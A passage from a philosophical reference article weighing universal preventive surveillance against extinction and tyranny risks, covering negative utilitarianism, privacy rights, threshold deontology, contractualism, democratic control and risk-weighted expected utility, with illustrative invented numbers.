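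The weighted sums change a lot if the tyranny is mild. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that it holds 60 units of happiness and 12 of suffering. The flip point then rises from 4.7 to about 9.4, close to the weight of 10 at which preventing extinction becomes bad in itself. For people with weights between 4.7 and 9.4, the choice depends almost entirely on how cruel an entrenched regime would be. That depends on the rulers' aims, which are hard to predict.

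Some people who put suffering first would still object to the mild regime. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry 2023) revises negative utilitarianism so that what matters is the frustration of needs. Häyry's summary, reproduced in the forum post *Exit Duty Generator by Matti Häyry*, lists two needs, not to suffer and not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed". On that account, a painless dictatorship does a great deal of harm. So, presumably, does a system that lets an officer question anyone at any moment, even if no dictator ever takes it over. Häyry's position is less simple than counting only suffering, but it explains why a contented population under total control might seem a bad outcome.

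### Do these views welcome extinction?

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it would require anyone who could painlessly kill every sentient being to do so. Knutsson traces this world destruction argument to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against a view of his own, and to R. N. Smart, who made it in English in 1958. The objection has particular force here because ubiquitous preventive surveillance is meant to catch the apocalyptic residual, and anyone running the system would have good reason to look for people who took strict negative utilitarianism literally.

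Rejecting surveillance is much less extreme than that, because the strict negative utilitarian in the worked example kills nobody and only declines to support a protective system that might become a tyranny. Many people who put suffering first also hold other moral commitments, such as respecting what others want to do with their lives, and most people want humanity to go on. But someone who believed only in minimizing suffering would have to defend the claim that a successful attacker had improved the world, which is the point of the objection.

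Knutsson's main reply is that the usual critics of negative utilitarianism face a similar objection. If somebody could kill everyone and replace them with beings who were slightly happier in total, traditional utilitarianism would recommend it. Dale Jamieson mentioned a version of this replacement argument in 1984, and philosophers have said little about it since, though they still cite the argument against negative utilitarianism. Knutsson adds that killing to prevent something worse, as when a police officer shoots a gunman, is usually easier to excuse than killing to bring about more happiness. He makes a good case that the objection gives no reason to switch from negative to traditional utilitarianism. His reply has no force against somebody who rejects both because both would permit killing everyone. Some philosophers who use the argument against negative utilitarianism also don't reject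 every form of the view. Arrhenius and his colleague Krister Bykvist have both used it, yet the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* quotes them describing themselves as "members of the negative utilitarian family".

Other replies appeal to what would happen in practice. Killing everyone would be extremely difficult, and a failed attempt could leave billions of survivors in misery. Even a successful attempt might lead to more suffering in nature or elsewhere in the universe. People who want less suffering also need the cooperation of people who want humanity to survive, and would permanently lose it if they tried to cause extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore urges them to compromise with those who hope for a long future and to work on making that future less cruel. These are strong reasons against violence, and anyone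 who accepts them has some reason to tolerate a surveillance system that others want, provided it has real safeguards against cruelty. But because these reasons depend on circumstances, they leave open whether an attack would be right if the circumstances changed.

A negative utilitarian might answer that a good person develops a character that makes mass killing unthinkable. Knutsson finds this unconvincing because, under the theory, the killing would still be right whenever it reduced suffering most. The theory might also imply that a few powerful people, such as a president, should be ready to do it. He applies the same criticism to traditional utilitarians.

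The remaining option is to add a limit that does not depend on consequences. Socrethics, a personal website on ethics, reports that philosophers who see a "totalitarian potential" in negative utilitarianism add human rights as a side constraint, a rule that people may not break even to reduce suffering. Unlike the practical replies, this rules out killing everyone under any circumstances. It also changes what surveillance a suffering-focused person can accept, because some of the rights that protect people from being killed for the greater good may also protect them from being watched for it.

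## Does watching everyone violate rights, and could a catastrophe justify it?

All utilitarians judge surveillance by its combined effects on people. On a rights-based view, the system could be wrong even if it improved the future on average. Someone who takes this view has to say which claims the system overrides. Privacy is the obvious answer, but it isn't clear how a person is harmed when software does nearly all the watching.

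### What a watched person loses

Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, distinguishes between collecting, accessing and using people's data. In the High-tech Panopticon, Bostrom's imagined system of cameras worn around the neck, the state collects nearly everything, but human officers see only what the software flags.

Philosophers disagree about whether collecting data about people is enough to reduce their privacy. Some think privacy is control over who can learn what about you, while others think you lose it only when somebody learns something about you. Kevin Macnish argues against the control account with the case of a woman who leaves her diary in a coffee shop, where a stranger keeps it for half an hour and hands it back unread. She lost control of the diary, but it seems odd to say she lost any privacy. Königs avoids the dispute by distinguishing "control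 privacy" from "access privacy" and asking why each matters.

To test control privacy, Königs imagines a stable and benevolent democracy that records everybody. Nobody can view the data illicitly, the state enforces only just laws, and it cannot change for the worse. He admits that he would feel uneasy even there, but he thinks the unease would be irrational, because people's feelings about surveillance come from real systems, none of which are like this one. If he is right, collecting data is objectionable only because someone might look at it or misuse it.

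Königs thinks access is objectionable in itself, so an official who reads your letters harms you even if he is perfectly virtuous and will never tell anyone. His evidence is that people feel exposed or humiliated when others see intimate facts about them, and this doesn't seem to be just fear of what will happen next. He concedes that he is appealing to intuition. Whether or not he is right, the risk of access is real. Employees of America's National Security Agency (NSA) have reportedly used its tools to spy on their partners, and security breaches have exposed the data of 50 million Turks and 223 million Brazilians. A breach of the Panopticon's archive could expose sound and video from almost everyone's life.

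The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom gives a reason to object to the system even if nobody abuses it. On this account, people are free when nobody dominates them, and one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, whether or not he does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because she depends on his goodwill. People wearing freedom tags might similarly depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the monitoring stations. A utilitarian multiplies the badness of tyranny by its probability, which surveillance raises by only a tenth of a percentage point in the worked example, but a republican thinks people lose some freedom even if no tyrant ever appears.

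Pettit thinks a state can hold power without dominating its citizens, and that it is legitimate to the extent that they control it together and on equal terms, though virtually no democracy meets this standard. A republican could therefore accept monitoring if citizens controlled it in this way. She would also have to consider the danger Bostrom describes. If anyone could destroy a city with a battery and two sheets of glass, everybody would live at the mercy of their neighbours.

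Surveillance also threatens freedom of thought and association. The Blog of the APA's *How to Preserve Privacy in the Age of Mass Surveillance*, by the philosopher Patrick Anderson, summarizes Alan Westin's 1967 account, in which privacy protects an inner space from manipulation, relieves the pressure to conform, lets people reflect on their own conduct, and lets them choose what to reveal to whom. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics*, Jeremy Bentham expected the inmates of his prison to discipline themselves because they could not see into the central tower and would assume that the supervisor was always watching. That might be an advantage in a prison, but in a whole society the same mechanism would work on people who have done nothing wrong.

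The Panopticon would reveal more of people's private thoughts than today's surveillance does. Bostrom notes that the authorities would not need to break encryption, because they could see whatever people typed or read on their screens. Königs adds that the possibility of future misuse already restricts people's freedom, because they adjust their behaviour in anticipation. Somebody might stay away from a political meeting because a later government could hold it against her. Small dissenting groups would probably suffer most, since many need to meet unobserved until the majority tolerates them. Bostrom also sees a benefit, because better enforcement might increase trust between strangers and make new kinds of association possible.

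### The denial of a moral right to privacy

Privacy can be valuable even if no one has a right to it. In *Unfit for the Future* and later papers, Persson and Savulescu deny that there is a moral right to privacy. But according to *The right to privacy unveiled*, the vast majority of philosophers and legal theorists who have considered the question accept such a right, though they disagree about what it is. Reductionists such as Judith Jarvis Thomson think it is just a cluster of rights over one's property and person. On this view, a burglar who reads your diary violates your rights because he broke into your house and handled your things. Many others think the right to privacy is a distinct right of control, a form of autonomy.

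Persson and Savulescu define a right to privacy as a right that others not acquire and keep certain true beliefs about us. In *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy*, they argue that nobody can have such a right, because acquiring information is not an action. If you hear your neighbours quarrelling through the wall, you learn something about them without doing anything. People can control how they seek information and what they do with it, so we can have rights against others planting microphones or blackmailing us, but not against their finding things out.

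This is a reasonable argument against a right that others never learn things about you. But it does little to defend the Panopticon, because a state would have to build the cameras, make people wear them and store the recordings, all of which are deliberate actions. Persson and Savulescu accept that the means of acquiring beliefs can violate rights. Reductionists could object too, because the state would force people to wear a device on their bodies. A government could also choose to delete its recordings, even though people cannot forget facts at will.

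One of their critics, Jan Christoph Bublitz, argued that people do have a right to privacy and that it stands in the way of biomedical moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu replied that it was unclear whether he had understood what they meant by the term. To that extent the dispute is about words, since both sides can say that compulsory tags need a justification. Denying the right matters more when a state can get information without touching anyone's body or property, for instance by filming public streets. Someone who denies it can object to the filming itself or to what the state does with the film, but not to the state's learning things that way.

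J. S. Taylor, another philosopher whom Königs quotes, argues that because law enforcement agencies may generally gather information about past events, the state should place all its citizens under surveillance "at all times and in all places". This inference is too quick, because investigators usually look into a particular event and need some reason to search a particular home. People accept their powers partly because of these limits, which Taylor's proposal would remove.

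### Rights as side constraints

If compulsory monitoring infringes a right, whether it could still be justified depends on how rights work. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. Someone who only wanted to minimize rights violations would violate one person's rights to prevent five similar violations, but someone who treats rights as side constraints would refuse. Nozick's reason is that people are separate, and there is no larger social being that makes a sacrifice now and benefits later. Someone who loses her life for others does not get it back because they gain.

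If these constraints have no exceptions, a government may not force an innocent person to wear a freedom tag, even if universal surveillance made extinction impossible and carried no risk of tyranny. This is hard to accept in Bostrom's imagined world where bombs are easy to make, because most people might be killed if the government respected their right not to wear a camera. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether people may violate the constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", saying that he hoped largely to avoid the question.

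Nozick also thought that a community could forbid activities that endangered others if it compensated those who lost out. A state might therefore make monitoring a condition of handling plutonium, which would affect few people. In Bostrom's story, though, the dangerous materials are glass, metal and batteries, so the same reasoning could allow a state to monitor almost everyone.

### Thresholds and small probabilities

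Threshold deontology is the view that rights hold until the harm averted by infringing them is large enough. Menges (2024), in *Climate change and state interference*, gives an example of such a limit. Suppose someone innocently threatens to break your children's little fingers, and you can stop him only by hurting him. You may break his finger, and perhaps even his leg, but you may not slowly torture him to death. Menges finds it hard to say exactly where the threshold lies, but he is sure there is one.

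Such examples usually involve harms that are certain to happen if nobody acts. In the worked example, surveillance reduces the chance of extinction by one percentage point, so there is a 99 percent chance that it makes no difference to whether humanity goes extinct. A threshold deontologist has to decide whether slightly reducing the probability of a vast harm counts as averting it.

She might use expected deaths. The table assumes that eight billion people are alive, and its last column uses Huemer's figure of 100 trillion future people.

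| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected deaths averted among people now alive | Expected future lives made possible |
|---|---|---|
| one percentage point | 80 million | 1 trillion |
| one in a million | 8,000 | 100 million |
| one in a billion | 8 | 100,000 |

Suppose, with a figure invented for illustration, that compulsory monitoring becomes permissible when it saves a million lives. If only people now alive count, the worked example easily meets this threshold, but a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk does not. If future people also count, that same cut exceeds the threshold a hundredfold. Governments could claim that almost any policy might change the chance of extinction by that much. A threshold deontologist who multiplies tiny probabilities by an enormous future will therefore find that the rights she recognizes almost never protect anyone, and in practice she becomes a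 total utilitarian.

She could instead require that the catastrophe be likely unless the state acts. Then a 5 per cent chance of extinction would not justify monitoring everybody, but Bostrom's easy bomb would. This fits how many people think about emergencies. But if humanity faced a hundred independent dangers of 5 per cent each, it would be more than 99 per cent likely to suffer at least one, and the state still could not infringe rights in order to deal with any of them. She could compromise by counting expected deaths but ignoring probabilities below some minimum. The minimum would be arbitrary, though so is the threshold itself.

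The size of the infringement matters too. Monitoring eight billion people to prevent 80 million expected deaths would avert one death for every hundred people monitored. Few threshold deontologists would dismiss so large a benefit, but the ratio makes the choice harder than "privacy against extinction" suggests. The system would also make entrenched totalitarianism more likely, and such a regime would violate far more important rights than privacy.

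### Claims of the living and the unborn

The people an attacker would kill also have rights at stake. States owe their citizens protection, as Menges argues in the case of climate change. He thinks it plausible that people have a basic right to their state's protection against harms like the 2022 heat in Europe, which killed more than 60,000 people. Anyone who shows that a protective measure infringes privacy therefore still has to resolve the conflict between the right to privacy and the right to protection.

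Many people think it is worse to violate a right than to fail to stop someone else from violating one. This doesn't help opponents of Menges's climate measures much, because wealthy states themselves cause much of the warming. By contrast, a state that declines to monitor its citizens has not itself released a pathogen, so the victims have weaker claims against it. There may be exceptions. Cremer and Kemp observe that the main creators of catastrophic hazards, such as arms industries, huge technology firms and powerful states, often control the means of surveillance. If a pathogen came from a state's own laboratory, the state would have a strong duty to prevent its release, but it could start by monitoring the laboratory.

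Contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Contractualists usually compare people's complaints one at a time, so many small complaints do not combine to outweigh a single very serious one.

People who never exist have no complaints. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent millions or billions of births. A contractualist who agrees can ignore the last column of the table. She then avoids the problem of an enormous future outweighing every right, but she also gives up Huemer's main reason for monitoring everyone.

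She still has to consider the people now alive. If the catastrophe would come within their lifetimes, surveillance would make each of them one percentage point less likely to die in it, but they would be monitored for life and face a slightly higher chance of living under a tyranny. One per cent is roughly an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident. Some people would wear a camera around their necks for life to remove that risk, but others would refuse, and it is hard to call them unreasonable. If surveillance cut the risk of death by twenty percentage points, refusing would be much harder to defend.

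That comparison looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Some contractualists instead compare the harms that people would actually suffer. On this view, someone killed by a pathogen has a much stronger complaint than someone who only had to wear a camera. But someone tortured for decades by an entrenched regime has an even stronger complaint, so the verdict could go against surveillance even though torture is the less likely outcome.

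Contractualism also treats the two disasters differently. If humanity dies out, its unborn descendants have no complaint, whereas the future subjects of a tyranny would exist and could complain. This counts against surveillance. But monitoring everyone would change who met whom and when they had children, so most of the regime's later subjects would not have been born without it. Unless their lives were worse than no life at all, the decision to build the system would not have made them worse off. They may still have a complaint under a constraint on imposing risks, like Knutsson's, which doesn't depend on whether they were made worse off.

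### Proportionality and necessity

Philosophers and lawyers who write about surveillance often apply two tests. A measure is proportionate if the reasons against it do not outweigh the reasons for it, compared with doing nothing. Menges gives the example of killing all humans to stop climate change, which would be effective but disproportionate. A measure is necessary if no morally better measure would achieve the same end about as well.

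Menges applies the proportionality test to monitoring every car in a country and watching areas prone to wildfires. According to one study, people caused 84 per cent of American wildfires between 1992 and 2012, so drones might discourage careless behaviour. Privacy is usually defended because it helps people shape their relationships and protects them from discrimination and dangerous governments. Menges replies that climate change threatens the same things. People who flee floods lose their neighbours, and they have little privacy in crowded refugee camps. States wrecked by disasters can be dangerous too, because they cannot feed or protect their citizens. He concludes that if protecting privacy conflicts with fighting climate change, there is good reason to fight climate change.

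The same reasoning seems even stronger for extinction, since the dead have no relationships to shape, but the two cases differ in how many people contribute to the threat. Nearly every driver contributes to climate change, so it makes sense to monitor all cars, but almost nobody is planning mass destruction. Menges discusses the objection that terrorist attacks are too rare and too varied for governments to predict from data about millions of people. Terrorists have flown airliners into buildings, driven a truck into a crowd in Nice and bombed commuter trains in Madrid. Critics of mass surveillance conclude that the state should instead watch people it has evidence against. Menges can set this objection aside because emissions are neither rare nor unusual, but a defender of the Panopticon has to answer it.

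The objection is weaker if everyone knows how to make the weapon. Software could look for somebody putting a battery and a metal object between two sheets of glass without having to predict who would do it. The objection is much stronger if nobody has foreseen the technology, because nobody could tell the software what to look for. Bostrom wants general protection against surprises, but detection would be least reliable in those cases.

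Menges also doesn't accept that a state may collect everything just because it may collect some information. He would assess each further measure separately, asking how much the information could affect people's relationships, expose them to discrimination or help an authoritarian government, and how much it would help to prevent the harm. Monitoring scientists who work with dangerous pathogens would probably be justified. Recording everyone at home would do far more damage, and its benefit would be only the harm it prevented that narrower measures would not.

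Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the narrower measures could achieve 0.7 points of the worked example's one-point cut in extinction risk without making tyranny more likely. The Panopticon would then cut extinction risk by only another 0.3 points, while still raising the risk of tyranny by 0.1 points. The ratio *a*/*b* falls from 10 to 3, so even a total utilitarian would reject the Panopticon if tyranny were more than twice as bad as an ordinary future is good. Without the narrower measures, she would reject it only if tyranny were more than nine times as bad as an ordinary future is good.

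Necessity is harder to assess. If Bostrom is right that narrower safeguards offer only partial protection, the Panopticon passes the test, and an opponent would have to show that it is disproportionate. But if the aim is only to prevent known dangers, many narrower measures could be tried first.

### False alarms and preventive detention

Even Königs's perfectly benevolent state could make honest mistakes. Suppose the detector considered earlier, which wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, never misses a plotter. If one person in a million is dangerous, it still flags about 1,000 innocent people for each real plotter, so a person it flags has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being dangerous.

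| Dangerous people | Number worldwide | Innocent people flagged | Innocents per dangerous person |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 8,000 | 8 million | 1,000 |
| one in ten million | 800 | 8 million | 10,000 |
| one in a billion | 8 | 8 million | 1 million |

The rarer dangerous people are, the more people surveillance wrongs for each one it stops. A government that believed it was looking for 8,000 people when there were only eight would wrong a million people for each one it stopped.

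How bad this is depends on what happens to the people flagged. Suppose the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each day, and a freedom officer could clear up each false alarm in a ten-minute conversation. The system would need about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, which is not many for eight billion people. An innocent person would get a call roughly every three years, or about 29 in a lifetime. That would be a nuisance and a repeated loss of access privacy, but it is not obviously a grave injustice.

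Bostrom suggests that, without a fully universal monitoring system, frightened states might preemptively imprison anyone whom some unreliable indicators gave a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He presents this as an extreme measure and doesn't recommend it. Someone who barely met that threshold would have a 99 per cent chance of being innocent. The people flagged by the detector above would fall short of even this threshold, since they are only a tenth as likely to be dangerous.

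His remark about jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter implies almost the same standard. It is a prediction about public opinion and may well be right. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer, but in his day no escaped criminal could destroy a city.

Someone who thinks side constraints are absolute must reject any such policy, because the hundred have done nothing to forfeit their liberty. A threshold deontologist might accept it, because if each plotter would otherwise kill a million people, a hundred wrongful imprisonments prevent a million deaths. A contractualist would compare one innocent prisoner with one person killed in an attack, and might well find that the person killed has the stronger complaint.

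The threshold deontologist permits the policy only if the ratio really is a hundred to one, which the state could hardly check. Neither plotters nor harmless people commit attacks while in prison, so the authorities could keep jailing a thousand innocents for each plotter and believe that the policy worked. If an attack did happen, their natural response would be to lower the standard and jail more people.

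Preemptive incarceration also looks unnecessary in many cases. Bostrom's notes mention milder measures, such as barring people under weak suspicion from getting the equipment they would need, or making only "individuals of heightened concern" wear freedom tags. Defenders of the Panopticon can argue that if officers could see what a suspect was doing, they would have less reason to lock him up, so it might reduce the number of innocent people in prison. In a world where bombs are easy to make, this could be the strongest rights-based argument for universal monitoring.

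### Who may decide

Consent can make some intrusions harmless, as when a doctor examines a patient who agrees. But a preventive surveillance system could not rely on everyone's actual consent, because plotters would refuse and the system would be useless. If consent matters here, it has to be the collective consent that voters give.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the choice of which risks to take must be democratic. Some people will welcome Bostrom's proposal and others will be appalled by it, and the decision whether to accept the danger of an authoritarian takeover should not rest on a single moral view. They want deliberative assemblies to examine policies like this one and a wider pool of ordinary citizens to approve them, because those citizens will bear the risk. They also think large and diverse groups make fewer mistakes than a wise few, and cite evidence that democracies prevent famines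 and make war less likely. This evidence concerns familiar problems and may not apply to a technology nobody has yet seen.

Cremer and Kemp also warn about the habit of reasserting authority through emergency powers, which they call the "Stomp Reflex". The United States, for example, adopted the Patriot Act, a broad expansion of government powers, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They cite a study in which more people died in natural disasters where executives used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and governments may claim more powers when a response is already going badly. Cremer and Kemp add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States.

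Democratic control may also be weaker than it looks. Congress created a secret court in 1978 to oversee the NSA's domestic spying, and Anderson reports that in its first four years the court granted every warrant the agency requested. In 2008 Congress gave telephone companies retroactive immunity for helping the agency. But after a newspaper revealed in 2013 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress formally ended the programme within two years. Voters can correct abuses they know about, but perhaps not when the government already records everything they say.

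A vote does not settle every question of rights either. Königs points out that most democratic theorists consider some laws illegitimate even if a proper majority passed them. A law that punished theft by boiling the thief in oil would be an example. He also worries that governments would use surveillance to enforce illegitimate laws. America's Drug Enforcement Administration has used a vast database of phone records to pursue drug offenders, and its immigration agency has searched millions of driver's licence photographs. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, but the Panopticon's cameras would also detect minor drug offences and late-night parties. Edward Snowden, who exposed the NSA's mass surveillance, thinks total enforcement of even pet-ownership rules would be intolerable.

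The timing of a vote could determine its result. Cremer and Kemp expect ordinary people to be cautious about extreme measures, but Bostrom expects the public to demand the Panopticon after several cities have been destroyed. Voters in calm conditions would probably be better informed about the danger of tyranny, but they might not yet believe in the danger of attack. The government might be unable to explain that danger without telling would-be attackers how to attack.

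It is also unclear whose vote should count. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom would call a state that refused the necessary safeguards a "delinquent" member of the international community. The rights-based case for this is that the state's citizens can accept a danger to themselves but not on behalf of foreigners, who have their own claim to protection. Bostrom allows that other mechanisms might replace surveillance if they prevent misuse almost perfectly, so a state with equally effective safeguards would have done nothing wrong.

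What other states could do about a country that fails to monitor its people is more troubling. Bostrom says in this paper that they would have grounds for complaint. Cremer and Kemp note that he earlier argued that a decision to develop a technology that could cause extinction is an act of aggression and can justify pre-emptively infringing a country's sovereignty. If that argument extended to a country that merely declined to monitor its people, it would allow neighbouring countries to overrule its voters by force, and those neighbours might be wrong about the danger. Cremer and Kemp's principle doesn't clearly favour the refusing country either, because people everywhere would bear the risk and there is no worldwide electorate to ask.

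## Does aversion to risk count for or against it?

A total utilitarian multiplies the value of each future by its probability and adds up the results. Many sensible people don't make important decisions this way. They insure their houses, for example, even though insurers usually collect more in premiums than they pay out. A cautious person might support surveillance as insurance against extinction, or oppose it because an entrenched tyranny may be the worst outcome. Which choice is more cautious depends mainly on how likely a good future is.

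### Weighting the worst outcomes

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, explains the leading theory of risk aversion with the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she will see 100 if the migration hasn't started and none if it has, and she thinks the two equally likely. The second reserve offers 50 species on average, so anyone who maximizes expected utility must choose it. Yet it seems reasonable to take the certain 49. Diminishing returns cannot explain this choice, because each new species is worth the same to her.

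Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows Sheila to take the 49. The calculation starts with the worst outcome an option could have and then adds each possible improvement on it. Expected utility multiplies an improvement by the probability *p* of doing at least that well. Buchak multiplies it by *R*(*p*) instead, where *R* is a function that represents the chooser's attitude to risk. It rises continuously from *R*(0) = 0 to *R*(1) = 1. For an option with three outcomes worth *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from worst to best, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the value is

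*u*₁ + *R*(*p*₂ + *p*₃)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *R*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂).

If *R*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *R*(*x*) = *x*ⁿ and *n* is greater than 1, *R*(*p*) is smaller than *p*, so the chooser gives improvements less weight than their probability and is risk-averse. The second reserve is then worth 0.5ⁿ × 100 species to Sheila, which is less than 49 once *n* exceeds about 1.03. The table shows how many species, seen for certain, would be worth as much to her as various chances of seeing 100.

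| *n* | 80% chance of 100 | 50% chance of 100 | 10% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 72 | 35 | 3 |
| 2 | 64 | 25 | 1 |
| 2.58 | 56 | 17 | 0.3 |

The last row is roughly the limit of what Buchak considers reasonable. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) reports that she thinks people may reasonably care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. With *n* = 2 they care three times as much. Risk aversion of this kind reduces the value of long shots by a far larger proportion than the value of likely gains. At *n* = 2, an 80 per cent chance of a gain loses a fifth of its value and a 10 per cent chance loses nine-tenths.

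Philosophers dispute whether it is rational to choose like this. The main evidence that it is comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a lottery with 100 tickets, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble that pays $1 million on 89 tickets, $5 million on ten and nothing on one. But they also prefer a gamble that pays $5 million on ten tickets to one that pays $1 million on eleven. Expected utility cannot explain both preferences, because the two choices differ only in what 89 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under either option. Buchak's theory can. Mogensen notes an old reply that the choices become consistent with expected utility if the outcomes include the regret of having passed up a sure million.

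Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs had both argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. Buchak answers in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that their arguments fail. In later work, Pettigrew accepts her theory and defends it against a two-trip version of the birdwatching example. On the second trip, the risky reserve has 100 species if the migration *has* started. Sheila gets 98 species if she takes the safe reserve both times, and is guaranteed 100 if she takes the risky one both times. Pettigrew replies that if she knows both choices are coming, the theory itself leads her to plan for the 100. If she doesn't know, she is no worse off than an expected utility maximizer who changes her mind on new evidence, since such a person can also accept two bets that together are certain to lose. Gambles that offset one another are a reason to be less cautious, but nothing could offset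 extinction or a permanent tyranny.

### Pettigrew's argument for a quiet end

Pettigrew argues that someone who adds up happiness as a total utilitarian does, but is moderately averse to risk, should prefer hastening human extinction to preventing it. He compares four futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. He changed the numbers between his January 2022 draft and an August revision, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022).

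| Future | Value, January | Probability, January | Value, August | Probability, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | nearly all the rest | 10¹¹ | nearly all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

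A donor can do nothing, or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund tries to secure a long and happy future, and the Quiet End Foundation tries to bring about a painless end to humanity. In the August version, a gift to the first lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, a gift to the second raises it by the same amount, and neither changes the relative likelihood of the other futures. The Happy Future Fund therefore makes both the long happy future and the long miserable one slightly more likely. Giving to it clearly has the highest expected utility, adding about a billion happy years. But for a donor whose risk function is *R*(*x*) = *x*ⁿ with *n* > 3/2, the order is reversed, with the Quiet End Foundation best and the Happy Future Fund worst.

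This happens because the best future is so unlikely. With *n* = 1.5 and the January numbers, the long happy future gets a weight of one in a billion, a thousandth of its probability. The long miserable future gets a weight of about 1.5 in a billion, one and a half times its probability, so it counts for more even though it is a thousand times less likely.

The condition *n* > 3/2 is stronger than Pettigrew needs. The order reverses at about *n* = 1.4 on the August numbers and at about 1.08 on the January numbers, which is hardly any risk aversion. But the January numbers are too favourable to his conclusion. There Pettigrew assumes that the Quiet End Foundation removes a fifth of the chance of a miserable future and only a five-thousandth of the chance of a happy one, though it is hard to see how bringing about extinction could affect the two chances so differently. The August version drops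 this assumption and is the better argument.

Pettigrew tested the August version by changing its assumptions. For *n* of at least 1.5, the conclusion holds whatever the initial probability of extinction. The conclusion is more fragile if the long happy future also contains art, science and other achievements that are valuable apart from the pleasure they give. At *n* = 1.5 the Happy Future Fund wins if these make that future more than about 2.5 times as good, but at *n* = 1.6 it loses even if they make it eight times as good. The result can also change if both charities spend some of their money on making good futures more likely, given that humanity survives. He ended the January draft unable to find a mistake in the argument but hoping there was one. In the version *The Monist* published in 2024, he is agnostic about what to conclude.

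The argument bears directly on surveillance, because Pettigrew imagines that people in the long miserable future might be enslaved to a small oligarchy, which would be an entrenched tyranny. He also explains how efforts to protect humanity could make such a future more likely. For example, virologists who engineer dangerous viruses to prepare for them might give a bad actor the means to hold whole societies to ransom. A surveillance system would be even more useful to an aspiring tyrant.

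### The calculation for surveillance

None of these philosophers applies Buchak's theory to surveillance, so the calculation here is this reference's own. It uses *R*(*x*) = *x*² and the invented numbers of the worked example. Tyranny is the worst outcome, at −*D*. Extinction is an improvement on it, at zero, and an ordinary long future is a further improvement, at *V*. The value of each option is therefore

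−*D* + *R*(chance of avoiding tyranny) × *D* + *R*(chance of an ordinary future) × *V*.

| | Without surveillance | With surveillance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding tyranny | 99.9% | 99.8% | −0.1 points |
| The same, squared | 0.998001 | 0.996004 | −0.001997 |
| Chance of an ordinary future | 94.9% | 95.8% | +0.9 points |
| The same, squared | 0.900601 | 0.917764 | +0.017163 |

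Surveillance gains 0.017163*V* and loses 0.001997*D*, so the risk-averse chooser favours it unless *D* is more than about 8.6 times *V*. For an ordinary total utilitarian the threshold is 9 times *V*, so squaring the probabilities hardly changes the verdict.

Now suppose the world is in much greater danger. The probability of extinction is 89.9 per cent without surveillance and 88.9 per cent with it. Surveillance still raises the risk of tyranny from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, and it raises the chance of an ordinary long future from 10 to 10.9 per cent. A total utilitarian's limit is still 9, because the changes in probability are the same. But the squared chance of an ordinary future now rises by only 0.001881, so the risk-averse chooser's limit falls to about 0.94. She therefore rejects surveillance if tyranny is as bad as an ordinary future is good.

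The next table gives the largest *D*/*V* at which surveillance is still acceptable, for various attitudes to risk and chances of an ordinary future without surveillance.

| *n* | Chance of 94.9% | Chance of 50% | Chance of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 4.5 | 0.94 |
| 2.58 (about Buchak's limit) | 8.4 | 3.1 | 0.25 |

When a good future is likely, extinction and tyranny are both among the worst few per cent of possibilities. With *n* = 2, a risk-averse chooser counts a small change in the chance of either at nearly double its size, so her aversion to risk hardly changes the comparison between them. When extinction is the likely outcome, an ordinary future is a long shot, like the 10 per cent chance of seeing 100 birds. She then counts an increase in the chance of an ordinary future at only about a fifth of its size, while still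 counting the extra danger of tyranny at double, so her aversion to risk counts against surveillance.

In the first case, risk aversion counts in favour of surveillance, because a cautious chooser will accept a greater burden in return for protection. In the worked example with *D* equal to *V*, the total utilitarian would accept an everyday burden from monitoring of up to about eight minutes a day. With *n* = 2, the limit is about 16 minutes. Risk aversion raises the limit if an ordinary future is more than about 20 per cent likely, and lowers it if the probability is smaller. Below about 10.6 per cent, the chooser rejects surveillance even if monitoring imposes no burden.

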